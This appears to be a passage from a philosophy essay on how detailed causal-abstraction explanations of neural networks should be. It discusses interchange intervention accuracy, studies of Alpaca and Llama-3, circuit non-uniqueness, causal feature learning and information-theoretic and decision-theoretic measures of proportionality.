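Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, compared algorithms with different levels of detail in Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. They told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price. The correct answer is yes for 3.50 dollars and no for 9.50. They used only ranges that were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars wide because Alpaca made too many mistakes on narrower or wider ranges. It answered 85 percent of the questions they used correctly.

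They proposed four algorithms, each of which always gives the correct answer. They looked for the variables with a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. They searched 7 of the model's 32 layers at a range of positions in the text, and ran each search three times. The table gives the best score for each algorithm.

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Best IIA |
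|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 |
| Mid-point distance | The middle of the range | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 |

When a random rotation replaced the learned one, the two boundary algorithms scored about 0.50 and the other two about 0.60. Scores far above 0.85 were unlikely, because the algorithms never make Alpaca's mistakes. Wu and colleagues therefore accepted both boundary algorithms as highly accurate and rejected the others. The score separated good hypotheses from bad ones, but the two accepted hypotheses differed in their level of detail.

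Both algorithms can be right, because marginalizing the variable for the upper limit turns the two-variable algorithm into the one-variable algorithm, whose last step compares the price with the upper limit directly. Wu and colleagues preferred the more detailed two-variable algorithm even though the one-variable algorithm scored slightly higher. They attributed the difference in scores to the difficulty of aligning several variables at once. They called the one-variable algorithm "sub-optimal" because it represents only one boundary, and in their summary they concluded that Alpaca uses the two-variable algorithm.

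Tests of generalization did not settle the matter either, because the two algorithms were tested under different conditions and their scores can't be used to rank them. The alignment for the one-variable algorithm scored 0.94 on the price range used to find it, 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, and 0.95 on a new range, 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. The two-variable algorithm scored 0.83 both when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

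The Alpaca study is weaker evidence for superfluous detail than the seven-valued variable is. Neither boundary score is perfect, and neither variable is redundant, because each comparison changes the answer for some prices. But the study does show that the score can fail to determine how many variables there are. Wu and colleagues similarly concede that an IIA of 100 percent would identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

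### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a large model, researchers can only test the algorithms they think of. But in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate algorithm. Their first example computes *exclusive or* (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. The network has two intermediate layers of three neurons each.

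They searched for explanations in two ways. The first starts from *circuits*, which are subsets of a network's neurons and connections. They ran every possible circuit as its own network and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for every way to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activity. The second starts from algorithms. They wrote logical formulas for XOR and searched the network for groups of neurons that matched each formula's intermediate steps with an IIA of 1.

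The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. The second search covered only two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect mappings, at least one for each formula.

In another XOR network of the same size, they tested all 56 formulas of limited depth, and four had a perfect mapping. One of the four computes "A or B" and "not both A and B", then returns true if both results are true. Another computes the complete answer a different way, then checks again that A or B is true. The first formula has two intermediate steps and the second has four, but both have perfect IIA.

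The extra check in the longer formula never changes the answer on ordinary inputs, but it can under intervention, because setting "A or B" to false can turn a true answer false. The longer formula therefore meets the non-redundancy condition, which concerns the values of a variable rather than the number of steps. An explanation can evidently be longer than the task requires even when every variable in it affects the answer in some case.

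Méloux and colleagues then repeated the searches on networks with two to five neurons in each intermediate layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit figures are underestimates because they skipped the largest circuits to keep the search manageable.

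Networks that learned up to four logical operations at once had fewer explanations for each, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Two equally detailed explanations can still place the same step in different neurons or divide the task into different steps, so much of this variety is unrelated to grain. The counts are therefore better evidence that faithful explanations are not unique than that they are too detailed. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity can solve the problem. In their experiments, it could not single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is enough reason to reject an entirely different candidate.

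### Surplus connections in language models

Results from such tiny networks might not carry over to language models, where nobody can list every candidate. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) instead extracted many circuits for a single task. The model had to continue a repeated sequence, such as producing D after A B C D A B C. The researchers varied only how common the words and word fragments were, using four frequency bands and a mixed sample. They ran each condition three times in five models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

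The circuits for different word-frequency bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare words were consistently larger. But connections found only in one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands, so these differences were weak evidence that the models handled rare and common words differently. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The larger circuits therefore contained much detail that contributed little to the behavior.

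Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the differences to the extraction method. It removes connections one at a time, and when a model has several routes to the same result, small differences in the inputs can decide which route remains. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small models to follow two different rules, and there the tests did find separate mechanisms. (Whether a penalty on circuit size would remove the surplus connections is a separate question.)

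The alternative circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, were not functionally interchangeable, so their differences can't all be surplus detail. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Non-uniqueness therefore also occurs outside toy networks, but only some of it comes from unnecessary detail.

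### The defender's reply

Someone who thinks fidelity secures proportionality can accept all of these examples and add the rule that researchers should choose the coarsest model with an IIA of 1. In the equality task, this means merging the values of the seven-valued variable while the score stays perfect. Merging all six unequal pairs into "different" doesn't lower the IIA. Merging "different" with "same" lowers the best possible IIA to two-thirds, because the algorithm can no longer distinguish sources whose left shapes match from those whose left shapes don't. The rule therefore selects the two-valued variable, which is the proportional one. On this reply, a perfect score no longer guarantees proportionality by itself, but requiring one limits how much detail a researcher can discard.

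## The view that proportionality means the coarsest faithful description

On this view, the proportional explanation is the coarsest model with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. Requiring an IIA of 1 excludes models that are too coarse, and choosing the coarsest of the rest excludes models that are too fine.

### Merging redundant values

As long as the variables stay fixed, the second step is mechanical. The researcher starts from a model with an IIA of 1 and works through the values of each variable:

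1. Take two values of the same variable.
2. Compare their effects in every context, that is, for every combination of values of the other variables.
3. If the effects agree in every context, replace the two values with one.
4. Repeat until every remaining pair of values differs in at least one context.

In the equality task, the seven-valued variable for the left pair of shapes has separate values for "triangle, square" and "square, triangle". Both make the output False if the right-hand shapes match and True if they don't, so the procedure merges them. Four more merges add the other unequal pairs. That leaves "same" and "different", which lead to opposite outputs in every context, so the procedure stops. The nine-valued version takes seven merges to reach the same two values.

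These merges cannot lower the score. Suppose $v$ and $w$ have the same effect in every context, and let $r$ and $s$ be network states that realize them. Because IIA is 1, the network's output on any tested base $b$ matches the model's prediction in both cases:

$$L(b; r) = H(b; v) = H(b; w) = L(b; s).$$

A merged value that covers both $r$ and $s$ therefore predicts both outputs correctly. The order of the merges doesn't matter, because if $v$ agrees with $w$ in every context and $w$ agrees with $u$, then $v$ agrees with $u$. So the values fall into fixed groups, and each variable has exactly one coarsest version.

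A researcher whose high-level model already has a perfect score can find redundant distinctions by inspecting the model's functions, which specify what each value does in each context. This doesn't require running the network, and no swap can reveal the redundancy.

When a variable affects the output only through an intermediate variable, the researcher works backward from the output, merging values that have the same effect on the next variable. Suppose a model of Sophie the pigeon has variables for the target's hue, the hue she sees, and whether she pecks. Scarlet and crimson targets produce different seen hues, so the researcher can't merge them at first. After merging the seen hues into red and not red, the researcher can merge the target's hues the same way.

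### Causal feature learning

The merging procedure starts with a high-level model that someone has already proposed. Causal feature learning starts at the other end, with raw low-level states, and builds the high-level variable from them. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, introduced the method for images that influence some behavior. Two images belong to the same group if showing either one would make the behavior equally likely:

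$$i \sim j \quad \text{if and only if} \quad P(T \mid \mathrm{man}(I = i)) = P(T \mid \mathrm{man}(I = j)).$$

Here $T$ is the behavior and $\mathrm{man}(I = i)$ means changing the image to $i$ while leaving everything else alone. Each group is one value of the new variable, which Chalupka and colleagues call the visual cause.

Manipulation matters because a feature of an image can predict a behavior without causing it. In their example, a horizontal bar in the image makes the behavior more likely. A hidden factor also makes the behavior more likely and adds a vertical bar to the image. The two bars predict the behavior equally well, but painting in a vertical bar doesn't change the behavior. Sorting images by what they predict would separate those with a vertical bar from those without, whereas sorting them by their effects leaves only two groups, those with a horizontal bar and those without.

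Chalupka and colleagues prove that, apart from a vanishingly small set of exceptions, each causal group consists of whole predictive groups. An experimenter can therefore sort images using observational data first, then run experiments to see which groups to combine. Researchers who study neural networks need this shortcut less because they can overwrite a network's internal states directly.

The first version required the experimenter to name the behavior in advance. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, group the effects as well as the causes. They describe the result as the coarsest description that keeps all the causal information, so a finer one would add none. They tested the method on 10,000 images and a simulated population of 100 neurons. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons fire in a single pulse 80 percent of the time, and a vertical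 bar made the same neurons fire in a 30-hertz rhythm equally often. The images had no effect on the other neurons, which fired in a rhythm of their own 50 percent of the time.

The algorithm estimates how likely each response is after each image, clusters images with similar effects and responses with similar causes, then merges clusters that still behave alike. It recovered the four kinds of image (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both, neither) and the four matching kinds of response. Clustering the responses by appearance would have split each kind of response in two, depending on whether the irrelevant neurons were in rhythm.

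Chalupka and colleagues compare effects after averaging over everything else that influences the outcome, which can mislead when the method is applied to networks. Suppose the right-hand shapes in the equality task match in half of all inputs. The output is then True half the time whether the left pair is set to "same" or "different". Comparing averages would merge these two values and leave the left pair with no effect. Comparing the values one context at a time avoids this mistake.

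### Proportionality as the coarsest determinate cause

Fang and Zhang turn this method into an account of proportionality in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*. An intervention that sets a high-level variable to a value is ambiguous, because many low-level states could realize that value. The intervention has a *determinate* effect if all of those states give the outcome the same probability. A cause variable is proportional if all its values have determinate effects and no coarser version of the variable has this property.

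The requirement that effects be determinate is the screening-off condition in probabilistic form, and it favors finer variables. The requirement that no coarser version would do serves as the non-redundancy condition and favors coarser ones. A model with perfect fidelity and no values left to merge meets both requirements, at least for the interventions researchers have tested.

Fang and Zhang also argue that coarser causes are better because claims about them are more informative. If a variable has determinate effects and makes a difference to the outcome, the same is true of every refinement of it. "Whether the target is red or not makes a difference to pecking" therefore entails "whether the target is scarlet or cyan makes a difference to pecking". The reverse does not hold, because someone who knows only about scarlet and cyan can't tell what happens with crimson.

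This argument works better for short causal statements than for the models in causal abstraction, which specify an outcome for every value. Anyone can derive the table for the two-valued variable from the full table for the seven-valued one, so a complete model that uses the coarser variable is simpler but not more informative.

Woodward doesn't count this kind of economy as part of proportionality. His later formulation permits coarse variables but doesn't require them. Kinney and Lombrozo illustrate the difference in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* with a light bulb. A switch with two positions can control the bulb, and so can a dial with ten, five that turn it on and five that turn it off. On Woodward's account, the switch and the dial are equally proportional causes because both give full control over the bulb. The merging procedure would instead reduce the dial's ten positions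 to two.

Woodward gave up the stricter requirement because of an objection by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, which Blanchard (2020) recounts in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*. Suppose $Y$ equals 6 both when $X$ is 3 and when $X$ is 22. It seems odd to insist that "because $X$ was 3" is a worse explanation than "because $X$ was either 3 or 22". Blanchard is not convinced that this example should overturn the verdict about Sophie, but it does show a drawback of the repair. The merging procedure uses only the effects of values to decide which to merge, so it treats 3 and 22 exactly as it treats scarlet and crimson, even if the merged value has no simple description.

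### Putting a number on excess detail

Several philosophers have tried to measure proportionality with information theory, which would allow comparisons between variables that fall short of the ideal. The *entropy* $H(X)$ is the average uncertainty about a variable's value, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect:

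$$I(Y; \hat{X}) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \hat{X}).$$

The hat shows that $X$ takes its value through an intervention, so that common causes of $X$ and $Y$ don't inflate the figure.

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, measure proportionality by dividing this quantity by the joint entropy of cause and effect:

$$\mathrm{PROP}(Y; \hat{X}) = \frac{I(Y; \hat{X})}{H(Y, \hat{X})} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid \hat{X}) + H(\hat{X} \mid Y)}{H(Y, \hat{X})}.$$

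The fraction on the right is a normalized form of a measure from Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*. Its numerator has one term for each way of being disproportionate. $H(Y \mid \hat{X})$ is the uncertainty about the effect that remains when the cause is known, which grows when the cause has too little detail. $H(\hat{X} \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about the cause that remains when the effect is known, which grows when the cause has too much. PROP is 1 only if each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect, and vice versa. A related measure divides by the entropy of the cause alone:

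$$\mathrm{SPEC}_e(Y; \hat{X}) = \frac{I(Y; \hat{X})}{H(\hat{X})}.$$

The three versions of the left-pair variable illustrate the idea. Suppose all nine ordered pairs of shapes are equally likely on each side. For each version, the table gives its entropy, the information it adds about the output once the right pair is known, and the ratio of that information to the entropy.

| Values of the left-pair variable | Entropy (bits) | Information about the output, given the right pair (bits) | Ratio |
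|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.918 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Seven | 2.642 | 0.918 | 0.35 |
| Nine | 3.170 | 0.918 | 0.29 |

All three versions are equally informative about the output, but about two-thirds of what the seven-valued variable records has no bearing on it.

The ratio in the table is only an illustration. It has the form of $\mathrm{SPEC}_e$, but Gebharter and Eronen do not hold other causes fixed. If the right pair is not held fixed, the left pair carries only 0.07 bits of information about the output, because the output depends on both pairs. PROP is then 0.040, 0.020 and 0.018 for the three versions. The ranking is the same, but even the two-valued variable scores close to zero.

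Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz proposed an earlier measure of proportionality in 2017. According to Gebharter and Eronen, a proportional cause on this measure maximizes mutual information with the effect and minimizes $H(X \mid Y)$, which also penalizes excess detail. Kinney and Lombrozo instead describe the measure as mutual information alone. Mutual information alone would give all three versions of the left-pair variable the same score, so it could not replace the merging procedure.

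These measures also depend on how often each value occurs. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues show in *Measuring causal specificity* that the specificity of a cause, a closely related notion, is well defined only given a probability distribution over the cause's states. If the only unequal left pair that ever occurred were "triangle, square", the seven-valued variable would have the same entropy as the two-valued one, and its ratio would rise to 1. The merging procedure gives the same answer however common each pair is.

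Both approaches depend on the choice of effect. Gebharter and Eronen consider four equally likely brain states that realize two mental states. If the effect has two values, one for each mental state, PROP is 1 for the mental state and 0.5 for the brain state. If the effect has four values, one for each brain state, the scores are reversed. They conclude that only empirical facts can settle which level is more proportional.

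A network's output raises the same issue. In the small network that computes whether two inputs are both true, two realizers of "true" led to different totals but the same label. The difference between the realizers is superfluous if the effect is the label, but not if it is the total.

### Franklin-Hall's objection

*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) argues that proportionality is either too weak to favor high-level explanations or so strong that it favors nearly empty ones. It criticizes Woodward's earlier, stricter formulation.

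To show that it is too weak, she describes the target's color with a variable that has only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so each value has a definite effect and the two effects differ. The values therefore can't be merged, even though each is a very specific shade. An alignment map allows something similar, because it can leave most of a network's activity patterns unlabeled.

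The natural remedy is to require the values to cover every circumstance that could bring about the effect or its absence. Sophie might also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her brain, so the variable that covers the most circumstances has one value for "red target or food or tickling or stimulation" and another for "none of these". This variable predicts pecking perfectly and has no redundant values, but Franklin-Hall says that explanations this abstract induce "explanatory hypoxia" because they convey so little about what actually happened. By the same standard, an ecologist couldn't explain a fall in rabbit numbers by a rise in fox numbers, but would have to cite a single factor that also included floods, hunters, influenza and earthquakes.

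Choosing the coarsest faithful description of a network can similarly produce too coarse a model. Marginalizing every internal variable leaves only the chain from input to output. If the researcher also merges the four shapes into a single input variable, its 81 values collapse into two, one for each output. This model is still perfectly faithful and now meets both conditions for proportionality. Its explanation is that the network returned True because it received the kind of input for which it returns True. Franklin-Hall mentions Molière's joke about such explanations, in which opium makes people drowsy because of its "virtus dormitiva", or power to cause sleep.

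The parallel is not exact, because Franklin-Hall compares explanations that cite a single cause at different grains. She sets aside cases in which one explanation opens a black box that the other leaves closed, because interventionists already have a standard for those. They count an explanation as better if it answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and opening the box always answers more. That standard favors the hierarchical algorithm over the input-output chain, but it also favors the complete trace of every neuron over the algorithm, so it selects the most detailed description instead of the coarsest.

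### Replies to the objection

Blanchard accepts that explanations should cover more possibilities, but only possibilities that exclude one another. A target can't be both scarlet and crimson, so red / not red covers more alternatives of the same kind as scarlet / cyan. Red / not red also keeps all the information in the narrower variable, since changing the target to cyan is one way of making it not red. Tickling is different because someone could tickle Sophie while showing her a red target.

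The broad variable also loses information. "She pecked because the target was red" conveys that changing only the color would have prevented the peck. "She pecked because of a red target, food or tickling" leaves open that she was tickled, in which case changing the color would have made no difference. Each explanation contains information the other lacks, so on Blanchard's version proportionality does not rank them. A separate principle favors the red explanation. Under that principle, an explanation should not suggest changes that would have made no difference in the actual situation, such as taking away food that nobody had offered.

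Fang and Zhang doubt the distinction between the two kinds of possibility, because the same broad variable can be defined as "red target, or tickling without a red target", and these alternatives exclude each other. They take proportionality to be relative to a space of possibilities that the investigator chooses. If only the color can vary, red / not red is the proportional variable. If tickling is among the possibilities, they see no problem in calling the broader variable more proportional.

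In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, McDonald reaches a similar kind of relativity through two rules for choosing a variable's values. The values must be *exhaustive*, so that the variable always takes at least one of them, and *exclusive*, so that it never takes more than one. Scarlet / cyan is not exhaustive when the target could be any color, but it would be exhaustive, and the right variable, for paint chips from a factory that makes only those two colors. McDonald adds that things that could occur together belong in separate variables. This gives a reason to keep tickling apart from color, though McDonald did not offer it as a reply to the overshooting problem.

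It also gives a reason not to merge the equality network's whole input into one variable, since the left and right pairs can vary independently. If the four shapes remain separate variables, none of their values can be merged, because changing any shape alters the output in some context. So the same network has either four input variables with three values each or one with two values, depending on which variables are chosen before the merging procedure begins.

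However, independence does not settle that choice. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, describes Woodward's related proposal to separate causes that people can manipulate independently and that work through distinct pathways. According to the survey, this requires precise criteria for telling interventions and pathways apart. Such criteria are especially necessary for neural networks, because researchers can overwrite every neuron independently, and a rule that separated everything they could manipulate independently would describe the whole network neuron by neuron.

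Another proposal in the survey is to weigh proportionality against *cohesion*, the similarity among the states that a cause groups together or among the processes by which they produce the effect. If Sophie's brain processed dark and light shades of red in very different ways, "dark red" might not be too specific, even though she would peck at light red too. Cohesion could also count against some merges in a network. In the hand-built equality network, "triangle, square" and "square, triangle" activate entirely different neurons in the left-pair group, and someone who cares about the process might want to keep them separate. The merging procedure does not account for this difference, because the two values have the same effect.

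The intuition about Sophie may also only partly carry over to networks. Blanchard limits the preference for moderate abstraction to explanations of single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, a list of all the ways to make them peck seems appropriate. A high-level model of a network is also a general explanation, so covering too many possibilities may not be a fault in it. The stronger objection to the input-output chain is that it omits how the network produces its outputs, which is what researchers wanted to know.

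Once someone has fixed the variables and the effect, perfect fidelity and the merging procedure together determine how many values each variable should have, but not which variables to keep. For example, the one-boundary and two-boundary algorithms for Alpaca, the language model that judged prices, have no values to merge, so both would remain candidates even if both had perfect fidelity.

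## The view that purpose and generalization fix the right grain

On the fourth view, the choice of variables and effect depends on what the explanation is for and whether it holds for untested inputs. A score computed only from a high-level model and a network can't show whether the model is proportional, because neither specifies the explanation's purpose.

The hand-built equality network shows how a change of purpose can change the right grain. The two-valued variable for the left pair is enough to predict the network's output. But a researcher might instead want to know what the network could learn if training changed only its later layers. Those layers could learn to respond only to "triangle, square", because each unequal pair has its own activity pattern, but they could not learn to respond only to two triangles, because the equal pairs all share one pattern. For this question, the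 seven-valued variable has the right amount of detail, while two values are too few and nine are too many.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining with it

Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard defend a version of this view in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. On their definition, a network implements an algorithm if someone can reversibly rewrite the network's variables, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, and then group the new variables into the algorithm's variables so that matched interventions on the network and the algorithm always have matching effects. They accept this as a minimal notion of implementation because it guarantees that a researcher can, in principle, control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much.

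They illustrate the gap with two algorithms for the equality task. The usual one compares the shapes in each pair and then checks whether the two results agree. The other compares only the first pair, then works out the answer directly from all four shapes. It has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but a researcher can reconstruct one from the first comparison and the answer. The second pair matches exactly when the answer is True if the first pair matches, and exactly when the answer is False if the first pair differs.

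So a system that runs the other algorithm also implements the usual one. But to set the first pair to "different", a researcher has to change two parts of the system at once, fixing the first variable and making the answer depend only on the last two shapes. Many people would say that this system doesn't really use the usual algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about good explanation rather than implementation. The distinction matters all the more because researchers can map almost any algorithm onto almost any network if there are no limits on the rewriting.

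They find it hard to imagine what more anyone could demand if the goal were to explain one precisely specified behavior of one system at one moment. But they give three reasons why this is almost never the goal. Researchers observe only a sample of a system's behavior and want to know what it will do in other settings. They may also want to predict what it will do after further training. And most tasks are open-ended. Nobody can list every instance of summarizing a text, for example, or say exactly what counts as one.

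Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation. If the child uses the usual algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows. If she fails, the internal state that seemed to represent sameness represents it only within a narrower domain.

This kind of generalization favors a coarse variable because "same / different" applies to arrows without change, while a variable with one value for each pair of shapes has no value for two arrows. Further training can favor a finer variable, as it did in the hand-built network. The three reasons explain why grain depends on more than present behavior, but they don't all favor the same grain.

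### An algorithm with the error built in

A perfect score can also lead researchers to a worse explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that almost follows the usual equality algorithm but treats one pair of different objects as if they matched, and so gives the wrong answer. A second algorithm that includes this error matches the network perfectly. By their strict definition, the network implements the second algorithm and not the first.

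Suppose the network makes this mistake whenever the last two shapes are a triangle and then a pentagon. If all inputs are equally common, this happens for one input in nine, and the usual algorithm has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.89, while the algorithm with the error has an IIA of 1. Both algorithms have two variables with two values each, and neither can be made coarser by merging values. If we require a perfect score and then pick the coarsest model, we would choose the one with the error.

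Geiger, Harding and Icard see reasons to prefer the usual algorithm. It is simpler, and routinely choosing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions. If the network is part of a larger system that treats the wrong answer as an error, later corrections may also bring the network closer to the usual algorithm.

The third reason concerns representation. On many philosophical accounts, a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. Under the usual algorithm, the neurons for the last pair represent whether the shapes match, and they misrepresent a triangle and a pentagon as matching, which explains the wrong answer. Under the other algorithm, the same neurons represent "the shapes match, or they are a triangle and then a pentagon". This representation is always correct, so misrepresentation can't explain the wrong answer.

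The argument shows that the more accurate algorithm isn't always more explanatory, but not that the simpler one always is. An engineer who needs to know when the network will fail should choose the algorithm that includes the error.

### Predicting behavior on new inputs

If a good explanation has to generalize, researchers can test whether the variables they find help predict what a network does in new conditions. Huang, Tao and colleagues tried this with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They used DAS to locate the variables of known algorithms on familiar inputs. They then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't matter, such as replacing dollars with lira or adding typos, and predicted which of the model's answers would be correct.

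Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, works as follows:

1. Run the model on a new input and record the state of the causal variable.
2. Copy this state into runs on familiar inputs that the model answers correctly.
3. Check how often the outputs change as the algorithm predicts.
4. The more often they do, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new input is correct.

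The idea is that if the model still computes the variable properly, it is probably still using the method that worked before. Huang and colleagues compared this check with the model's confidence in its answers and with *probes*, small classifiers trained to recognize correct answers from the model's internal activity, whether or not that activity affects the output.

The experiments covered five tasks with two changes each, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The measure, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows one change per task. The confidence column gives the best of four versions, and the probe reads the last position in the prompt.

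| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after (%) | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging prices, new currency format | 96, 91 | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Choosing the right name, new language | 98, 83 | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Recalling facts, new worked examples | 90, 78 | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple-choice exam, added distraction | 65, 55 | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
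| Following an instruction, new wording | 97, 92 | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 tests and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. The price and instruction results depended on extracting the answer from the model's text. On those tests, a version that compared only the first few words or word fragments scored 0.624 and 0.655, lower than using the model's own confidence. Someone must also propose an algorithm before the method can be used. Its advantage was small on the exam, where the questions share little beyond their multiple-choice format.

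Variables with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some representations in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest using predictive success to choose between representations with similar IIA.

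This is good evidence that representations with nearly perfect scores can still differ in ways that matter for generalization. But they compared candidate locations for the same variable, not coarse and fine versions of it, so their results don't show that better prediction would lead researchers to the proportional grain.

### What a decision-maker would pay to know

The philosopher David Kinney connects grain to purpose through the price of information. In *Getting the Details Just Right* (2018), he argues that an explanation has the right amount of detail for someone if it includes everything that person would pay to know and nothing that is worthless to them.

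In his example, Smith sells life insurance and Jones has applied for a policy. If Smith would insure some light smokers, it is worth paying to find out how much Jones smokes. If Smith never insures smokers, this information can't change her decision, and "Jones developed lung cancer because he is a smoker" is a better explanation for her than one that gives the number of cigarettes.

Decision theory makes this precise. Let $C$ be the cause, $e$ an outcome, $a$ an action and $u(a, e)$ the payoff. Someone who learns the value of $C$ before choosing an action can expect a payoff of

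$$W(C) = \sum_c p(c)\, \max_a \sum_e p(e \mid \hat{c})\, u(a, e).$$

If $C'$ is a coarser version of $C$, the extra detail is worth $W(C) - W(C')$.

For example, suppose Smith earns 1 on a policy if the client stays healthy and loses 9 if the client gets cancer, so selling pays only when the risk is below 10 percent. Half of her applicants don't smoke and have a 1 percent risk. A quarter smoke heavily and have a 20 percent risk, and the rest smoke lightly. If light smokers have a 5 percent risk, Smith expects to earn 0.45 per applicant when she knows only whether applicants smoke and 0.575 when she knows how much they smoke, so the detail is worth 0.125 per applicant. If light smokers have a 12 percent risk, she turns away all smokers either way, so the detail is worth nothing.

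In the second case, "smoker" fails the screening-off condition, because light and heavy smokers still have different risks of cancer. A proportional variable would distinguish them, but Smith doesn't need that distinction. Kinney's criterion therefore allows an explanation to omit real causal information. In *On the Explanatory Depth and Pragmatic Value of Coarse-Grained, Probabilistic, Causal Explanations*, Kinney (2018) argues that when causes are probabilistic, a more proportional explanation isn't always a deeper one.

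*Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) builds this idea into causal feature learning, which groups low-level states by their effects. In the paper's example, the chance of dying before 50 is 2.6 percent for Marlboro smokers, 2.4 percent for smokers of other brands, and 0.1 percent for non-smokers. In each group, the chance of living past 90 is the same as the chance of dying before 50. The original method keeps Marlboro separate from other brands because of the tiny difference in these chances. It also merges dying before 50 with living past 90, because the two are equally likely within each group.

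Kinney and Watson add the decision-maker's preferences as an input. Their method merges two outcomes only if the decision-maker values them equally, and it merges two causes if both are the best choice or neither is. It therefore combines the cigarette brands and keeps early and late death separate. However, a cause can have only two values, "best" and "not best", so the method treats a slightly worse choice the same as a disastrous one. This suits someone who will certainly take the best option, but not someone who may have to settle for another.

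They also applied both methods to weekly data on winds and sea temperatures in the Pacific. The original method found four wind patterns, including those behind El Niño and La Niña. For an imaginary decision-maker who strongly preferred a sea temperature of 26°C, the new method found only one distinct wind pattern, an extreme version of the one that leads to El Niño.

### Simplicity among other virtues

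Someone who wants an explanation for many purposes may prefer a general list of what makes explanations good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compile such a list for mechanistic interpretability from four traditions in the philosophy of science. The main virtues are:

- **Fit to the evidence.** An explanation should be accurate about known data and make precise predictions.
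- **Unification.** It should account for many observations together.
- **Consistency and falsifiability.** It should not contradict itself, and tests should be able to prove it wrong.
- **Simplicity.** It should not be more complicated than necessary.
- **Fruitfulness.** It should predict data that nobody had when they proposed it.
- **Being hard to vary.** Small changes should make it worse.
- **Lawfulness.** It should appeal to general principles.

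They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. They rate circuit explanations based on causal abstraction highly for accuracy, moderately for simplicity and poorly for fruitfulness. Huang and colleagues' results from the same month suggest that the fruitfulness rating is too low where researchers already know a good algorithm.

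Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures of simplicity that can rank explanations differently: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They regard the choice of measure as an open question for interpretability. The two-valued and seven-valued versions of the equality algorithm have the same number of variables, so counting variables can't distinguish them, though counting values can.

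Being hard to vary comes closest to a ban on superfluous detail. On their definition, an explanation $E$ has this virtue if no small edit would increase

$$\log(\mathrm{Acc}(E)) - k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the known data if $E$ is true and $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. Merging two redundant values of the seven-valued variable leaves accuracy unchanged. If it also lowers complexity, the seven-valued explanation fails the test. Merging "3" and "22" into "3 or 22" may not lower complexity, so the formula could avoid the odd merges that troubled Woodward. Whether it does depends on the measure of complexity, which is the part that remains open.

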